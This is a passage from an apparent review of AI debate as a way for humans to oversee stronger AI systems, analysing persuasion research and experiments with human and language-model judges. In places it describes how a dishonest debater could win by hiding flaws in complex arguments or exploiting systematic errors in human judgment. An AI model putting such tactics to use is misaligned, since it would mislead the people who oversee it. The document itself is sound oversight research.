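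In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), one debater breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other gives the probability that each is true instead of having to point to the false one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that a debater could force a draw under the older rules by hiding a flaw, and that the new scoring is meant to make this a losing strategy. The method requires arguments that still hold when their parts contain small errors.

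Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, turn that requirement into a rule of the debate. Suppose Alice's claim is true if most of the correct papers in a field support it, and she says that two thirds of the papers do. If she is wrong about the claim, at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones she has misdescribed (2/3 − 1/2). A paper picked at random from her supporting two thirds then has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her:

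(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

Ten such picks would catch Alice about 94 per cent of the time. But if she says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single misdescribed paper could reverse the result, and her opponent would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, she loses if her opponent shows that her case is this fragile.

The drawback is that Alice also loses if her fragile case happens to be true. Li and colleagues prove that better rules alone can't fix this, because no procedure can do substantially better on the same problem if it treats human judgments as yes-or-no answers and ignores how people reach them. Barnes and Christiano had already suspected that many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither short nor robust enough to check.

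The proofs also assume that people judge the final, simple claims correctly. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2026 in which a dishonest debater can win by exploiting systematic errors in human judgment, though a varied jury may reduce the risk. The complexity objection is therefore weaker than it was in 2020 for robust arguments, but about as strong for fragile ones.

### Good conduct and persuasive success

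An honest advocate might still lose if arguing properly made it less persuasive. O'Keefe looked for such a conflict in *Persuasive Success and Normatively Desirable Argumentative Conduct* and mostly didn't find one. Refuting objections meets an advocate's duty to defend its position and also persuades slightly better than ignoring them. Stating the conclusion openly (*r* = .10), naming sources (.07) and spelling out the supporting argument (.14) also make a message more persuasive.

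This is good news for honest advocates, but dishonest ones can do all of these things too, so honest advocates gain an advantage only when the audience pays close attention. O'Keefe reports that the more carefully people examine a message, the more strong arguments outperform weak ones, so an advocate with a poor case would prefer a careless audience. A rival who points out the gaps in that case makes the audience more careful. Close attention favours the truth only to the extent that the arguments people find strong tend to be true.

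There is also reason to doubt that explicitness helps in a debate. Fully spelled-out arguments were more persuasive in experiments, but no opponent was there to object. O'Keefe acknowledges that such arguments give listeners more to object to, and a rival AI would go through every premise. *Potential Conflicts between Normatively-Responsible Advocacy and Successful Social Influence* (2007) adds that responsible advocacy and successful persuasion are not entirely compatible, even without a rival.

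### How far the findings transfer

The prediction that people will change their views less is the safest of the six, because it rests on experiments in which people heard two opposing sides. The predictions about refuting arguments and admitting drawbacks are less certain. They come from studies of fixed texts, each by a single author, whereas an AI debater can adjust each turn to what its rival has just written.

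For sidedness and other message features, the average effects are also small compared with the variation around them. In O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, strong arguments beat weak ones by an average of .190, but the prediction interval extends below zero (−.084 to .437). A single debate could easily go against any of these predictions, and that wouldn't show that the prediction is wrong on average.

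Each prediction considers one feature alone, but a debate combines refutation, warning, speaking order and perhaps admissions. O'Keefe and Hoeken found no direct evidence on what happens when a message combines several features. In related research on programmes to change behaviour, combinations sometimes worked better than single methods, sometimes worse and sometimes about the same. Seeing an opponent might, for example, make judges more alert to refutations, or so suspicious that they ignore both sides.

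Nearly all of this research measured persuasion rather than accuracy, so it can't show whether a judge who doesn't change their mind after hearing both advocates has rejected a false claim or failed to correct a mistake.

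## Experiments in which two AI systems argue before human judges

Two recent experiments recorded each judge's opinion on questions with known answers, then had AI systems argue about those questions. In both, judges were right more often after a debate than before it, but hearing a single AI advocate did not make them more accurate overall. Neither experiment was designed to test the predictions from persuasion research, but the results are relevant to some of them.

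### Early experiments and the hidden text

In the first attempts, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues used short debates to help people answer hard questions about long texts. According to a summary by Carro and colleagues, the debates did not make the judges more accurate.

Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023, when they let debaters read a text hidden from the judge. Their main comparison used human debaters. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy. Two of the researchers judged 36 of the debates and got them all right. By a rough calculation, the other judges were right in about 81 per cent of debates, so the researchers' skill probably explains only a small part of debate's advantage.

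In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a text that, again, the judges could not see. They made the models more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and keeping the one a judge liked best. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, so the added skill helped true answers more than false ones. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. Compared with consultancy, debate also led human judges to make fewer mistakes, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right.

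When judges can't see the text, a debate can easily help them by supplying facts from it. Suppose only the two debaters have seen the injury records for the junctions the town has already converted. The judge can only guess, so any accurate fact from the records is useful. If the judge has the records too, a debate can help only by explaining them, and a judge who misreads the figures may misread the explanation as well.

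People who supervise AI systems will face both situations. An AI system may know facts that its supervisor can't look up, or both may have the same computer program but only the AI may understand it. Kenton and colleagues compared the two situations in 2024, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy in every type of task. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, and results on other tasks were mixed. *Arguing for the Truth* adds that stronger debaters led to more accurate judges, as Khan and colleagues had found.

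### Judges with mainstream and sceptical beliefs

Rahman and colleagues tested AI debate on claims about which many people already have firm opinions. The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, published in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, covers COVID-19 and climate change. Human judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The difference was 10 points for COVID-19, so it was presumably about 4 for climate change.

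For the COVID-19 experiment, Rahman and colleagues chose 121 claims that experts had already checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They screened 650 people and selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The language model GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. It received reference sources to cite, so it had some information the judges lacked. Both formats lasted three rounds, and judges could ask questions.

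The last two columns of the table count the sessions in which a judge changed answers. They follow from the published percentages.

| Judges | Format | Sessions | Right before | Right after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% | 20 | 36 |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% | 52 | 35 |
| Sceptical | Debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% | 23 | 38 |
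| Sceptical | Consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% | 33 | 44 |

The second advocate in a debate mainly kept judges from abandoning a right answer. Judges who started out right changed to the wrong answer in 15 per cent of debates, compared with 31 per cent of consultancies. Debate corrected mistakes no better than consultancy did. Judges who started out wrong ended up right in 45 per cent of debates and 46 per cent of consultancies.

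Overall accuracy was 70.1 per cent after debate and 60.0 per cent after consultancy. The judges in the debate sessions had started 1.8 points higher, so about 8 of the 10 points reflect what happened during the sessions. Because the 68 participants each judged several claims, the 896 sessions carry less information than 896 separate people would, but the difference in accuracy is probably large enough to survive a correction for this. The published averages also imply that about 68 people judged consultancies and only about 51 judged debates. If the missing 17 were weaker judges, their absence would slightly inflate the accuracy figure for debate, though the similar starting accuracies make a large bias unlikely.

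#### Did debate help one group more?

Measured from where they started, mainstream judges, who already trusted the scientific consensus, gained 6.9 points from debate, and sceptical judges gained 7.0. The abstract gives an improvement of up to 15.2 per cent for mainstream judges and 4.7 per cent for sceptical ones. Those figures are the gaps between debate and consultancy at the end, so they don't show that debate helped mainstream judges three times as much.

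When the consultant argued against a correct answer, mainstream judges kept that answer only 39.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.9 per cent for sceptics. Perhaps people who trust mainstream science are quicker to defer to an AI system that cites journals, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate evens out the two groups' performance and that consultancy favours the sceptics. The first conclusion is well supported, since the groups finished within about two points of each other. The second is less certain, because the difference between 15.2 and 4.7 is about 1.7 standard errors by a rough calculation from the published percentages, a little short of the usual standard for significance. In the older research on single messages, O'Keefe also found that the audience's initial position made little difference.

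#### Confidence

Someone who has to act on a judge's decision needs to know how far to trust it. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the judge was right and 0 if not. A judge who is 80 per cent sure scores .04 when right and .64 when wrong, and lower scores are better. The average was .231 after debate and .335 after consultancy.

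This is a clear advantage for debate, but a judge who always said "50 per cent" would score .25. Judges' confidence was therefore only slightly more useful than no information after a debate, and worse than none after a consultancy. Judges in both formats were overconfident, especially those who were more than 80 per cent sure. The 0-to-100 scale may exaggerate the problem. On a question with two possible answers, someone who reports 30 per cent confidence probably means "not very sure", but Brier scoring counts this as a belief that the other answer is more likely.

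Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after became 20.0 per cent more confident after a consultancy and 9.9 per cent more confident after a debate.

#### A truth advantage that needs an opponent

Rahman and colleagues published enough detail to compare how persuasive the consultant was when it was right and when it was wrong. Judges' accuracy rose from about 62 to 84 per cent in the 218 sessions where it argued for the right answer, and fell from about 61 to 37 per cent in the 230 where it argued for the wrong one. The single advocate was therefore about as persuasive when wrong (a shift of 23.5 points) as when right (about 22 points).

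Accuracy rose by almost 7 points with debate, whereas it should have stayed about the same if the two advocates' effects had simply added together. In the invented example earlier, a 9-point gain from adding a second advocate required true arguments to be twice as strong as false ones. Here, as far as judges could tell, the consultant's true arguments were no stronger than its false ones.

One explanation is the idea behind AI debate, that a false argument may sound as good as a true one only until someone replies to it. The results fit this idea but can't establish it. The margin of error on the consultant's two effects is wide enough that true arguments could have been noticeably stronger than false ones even without a reply, and then the gain in debate would need no special explanation.

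### A stricter test with unfamiliar science

In their 2026 paper, accepted at NeurIPS, Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about, unlike COVID-19, which most people in 2025 had heard a good deal about. One subject was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules. The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and had no hidden text. The researchers collected 507 human judgments across five experiments.

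| What people read | Right before | Right after | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | .118 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy doesn't. The *p* of .028 in the first row means that a change this lopsided would be unlikely if debates misled people as often as they corrected them. But the result is less secure than it looks, because that group's initial accuracy was unusually low.

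The percentages in the first row fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. There were only two answers to choose from, so if the debate had confused everyone into guessing at random, accuracy would still have risen from 41.3 to about 50 per cent, which is more than half of the reported gain. That is an extreme case, but judges who find two arguments equally convincing may well end up guessing.

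Final accuracy avoids this problem, but the result is less impressive. Guessing would produce a result at least as far from an even split as 53 right answers out of 92 about one time in six. If the consultancy group numbered 80, which fits its figures, the debate group's final accuracy was 8.9 points higher, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. The debate group also improved by 18.8 points more than the consultancy group, but that comparison attributes all of its recovery from a bad start to debate. A fair estimate lies between 8.9 and 18.8 points.

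The paper's own data allow a better test. The people in the last two rows also read debates and answered again before any discussion began. Their percentages fit groups of 127 and 105. Combined with the original 92, that makes 324 people, of whom 48.5 per cent were right before the debate and 58.6 per cent afterwards. The starting score is now close to chance, and guessing would produce a final score this far from 50 per cent less than once in 300 tries. The gain falls from 16 points to 10, but the evidence for it is much stronger.

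The comparison with consultancy is still weak, because only about 80 people heard a consultant. The larger debate group finished 9.9 points ahead, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Rahman and colleagues found a similar gap of 10 points with a different AI model, different questions and many more sessions, which makes chance a less likely explanation for either result.

#### How many people did debate mislead?

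Carro and colleagues write that debate "corrected far more beliefs than it reversed". Their *p*-value of .028 implies that at most 15 of the 38 people who started out right ended up wrong. If more than 15 had, more than 30 others would have had to move the opposite way to produce the net gain of 15, and a test of that split would have given a higher *p*-value. The researchers had also raised their *p*-values to allow for the number of tests they ran, so the number who ended up wrong is probably well below 15. In Rahman's debates, 15 per cent of the judges who were right at first changed to the wrong answer. The same rate among 38 people would be about six.

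#### Does the benefit spread?

A debate would be more useful if people could apply what they learned to other questions. In one example, a judge who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed reads a debate about American policy in the 1970s. One side says the policy limited an existing market, and the other says it dealt with exploratory research. The judge then answers a question about whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. A judge who learned from the debate that supersonic airliners did fly should find this easy.

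People got 58.4 per cent of such questions right, almost the same as people who answered about the claim debated. Carro and colleagues take this to suggest that the benefit carries over. However, the margin of error on the difference runs from −15.0 to 13.3 points, which is consistent with both complete transfer and none. The *p* of 1.0 isn't evidence against transfer either, because the adjustment for multiple tests can push a *p*-value that high. Without the adjustment, guessing would produce a result this far from 50 per cent about one time in seven.

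#### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues also combined their judges' answers into group votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1 to 62.5 per cent, or from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when more confident judges' votes counted for more. These gains of nearly 20 points are the largest in the paper, but they come from the same answers as before, and voting itself produced part of the increase.

A majority vote exaggerates whatever tendency the individuals have. If three people each have an independent 60 per cent chance of being right, their majority is right about 65 per cent of the time, but if each has a 45 per cent chance, the majority is right only about 43 per cent of the time. The individuals behind these votes went from roughly 47 to 61 per cent, so voting lowered the starting figure as well as raising the final one. For someone choosing a procedure, the useful comparison is between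 61 per cent for a single judge after a debate and 62.5 or 65.3 per cent for a group.

Discussion produced no clear improvement. People who talked a debate over with each other went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent, and people who discussed it with two AI models went from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, a change well within chance.

Counting only the most confident judges improved accuracy more. Among judges who were at least 75 per cent sure after a debate, 74 per cent were right, compared with about 61 per cent of all judges. Raising the threshold to 85 per cent barely improved accuracy further and left only 27.6 per cent of the judgments, so a supervisor who used it would need another way to decide the rest.

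#### The same debates with AI judges

Language models gained much less from these debates. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3 per cent of the time before reading them and 78.9 per cent afterwards, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Most of the other models that Carro and colleagues tested without assigning them a belief changed little or got worse.

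Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The relevant facts were probably in the models' training data, whereas the people had not seen them. If so, the human gain of 10 points resembles the gains in the hidden-text experiments, because in both cases the judges lacked relevant information. The same gain may therefore not occur with a supervisor who has all the facts but can't work out what they imply. The questions were also simple, and the researchers wrote the claims themselves without having experts check them.

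### When both sides are wrong

In both experiments, one of the two answers was always right, and the judges had reason to assume so. When two AI systems answer a real question, both may be wrong. A judge who thinks one of them must be right will then pick a false answer with some confidence.

Elasky and Nakasako found a large effect of this kind with a language model as judge. In some of their debates on programming problems, two AI systems each proposed a solution and defended it. When both solutions were wrong, the judge's verdicts were right 11 per cent of the time after debates and 62 per cent after consultancies, in which the judge heard a single advocate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that two confident debaters answering each other's objections make it seem that one of them must be right, while a judge who hears only one advocate stays more sceptical.

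People might behave differently, but the result still limits what a supervisor can conclude from the 10-point advantages. In practice, a consultant can be wrong, and so can both debaters in a debate, but the human experiments included only the first case. Kenton and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by letting AI systems choose which answer to defend. Their judges, again language models, accepted the wrong answer less often in debates than in consultancies.

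### Checking the six predictions

Rahman's results support the prediction that people change their views less when they also hear a rival. Judges changed their answer in 26 per cent of debates and 37 per cent of consultancies. The difference was significant for mainstream judges but not for sceptics.

A more direct comparison uses only the consultancies in which the AI argued against the judge's first answer. Sixty per cent of those judges changed their minds, compared with 26 per cent in debates, where one AI argued against the judge's first answer and the other defended it. Brenner's legal cases showed the same pattern. Elasky and Nakasako found the reverse with a language model as judge. Debates changed 21 per cent of its verdicts, and consultancies changed 4.6 per cent.

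The prediction that a visible opponent works as a warning is harder to assess. Fewer judges changed their minds in debates, as the prediction implies, but the opponent's arguments alone could explain that. In the older experiments, warnings did little for people who had no strong interest in the topic, so if the opponent worked as a warning, judges who were unsure at the start should have gained little protection. In Rahman's COVID-19 sessions, they seem to have gained at least as much as confident judges. The published percentages imply that 2 of 17 unsure judges with a right answer abandoned it after a debate, compared with 11 of 27 after a consultancy. For confident judges, the rates were 13.1 and 26.7 per cent. This is only weak evidence against a warning effect, because so few judges were unsure. A proper test would tell some people that an opponent is coming and then let them hear only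 one side.

Neither Rahman's nor Carro's experiment tests whether an AI advocate does better by refuting its rival than by ignoring it. All the debaters were free to reply to each other, and the researchers didn't compare debaters that replied with debaters that didn't. *When does debate help a weak judge?* comes closer by comparing full debates with versions that stop after the opening speeches, again with language models as judges. A later edition reports that a full consultancy led judges to accept wrong answers much more often than either a debate or a proposed answer with no further advocacy. An unopposed advocate therefore misleads judges more the longer it argues. But cutting the later speeches removes new supporting arguments as well as refutations, so even this design doesn't isolate the effect of answering an objection.

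The prediction about admitting drawbacks is also untested. Carro's rules required each debater to argue consistently for its assigned side, and conceding an important point would have come close to breaking that requirement. The researchers set this rule because Claude's training encourages truthfulness, and they worried that a model defending a false claim would drift toward its opponent's position and largely restate it.

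Testing whether it helps to refute a rival's case in advance would require one AI to speak long before the other. Carro's debaters wrote at the same time, and Rahman's two debaters spoke one after the other within each round, so judges never had only one side's case for long.

The timing of the judgments also leaves most of the prediction about speaking order untested. Judges in both experiments gave their final answer as soon as the arguments ended, so the results can't show whether a delay would favour the first speaker. Carro and colleagues showed each debate in both orders, but their averages don't show how much the order mattered.

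A delay could also shrink the gain in accuracy. If corrected beliefs fade as quickly as the changes of opinion in Hackenburg's conversations did, many of the judges who learned from a debate that supersonic airliners existed will have gone back to thinking they didn't. This matters a good deal to anyone who hopes AI debates will leave the public better informed, though little to a supervisor who needs only one immediate verdict.
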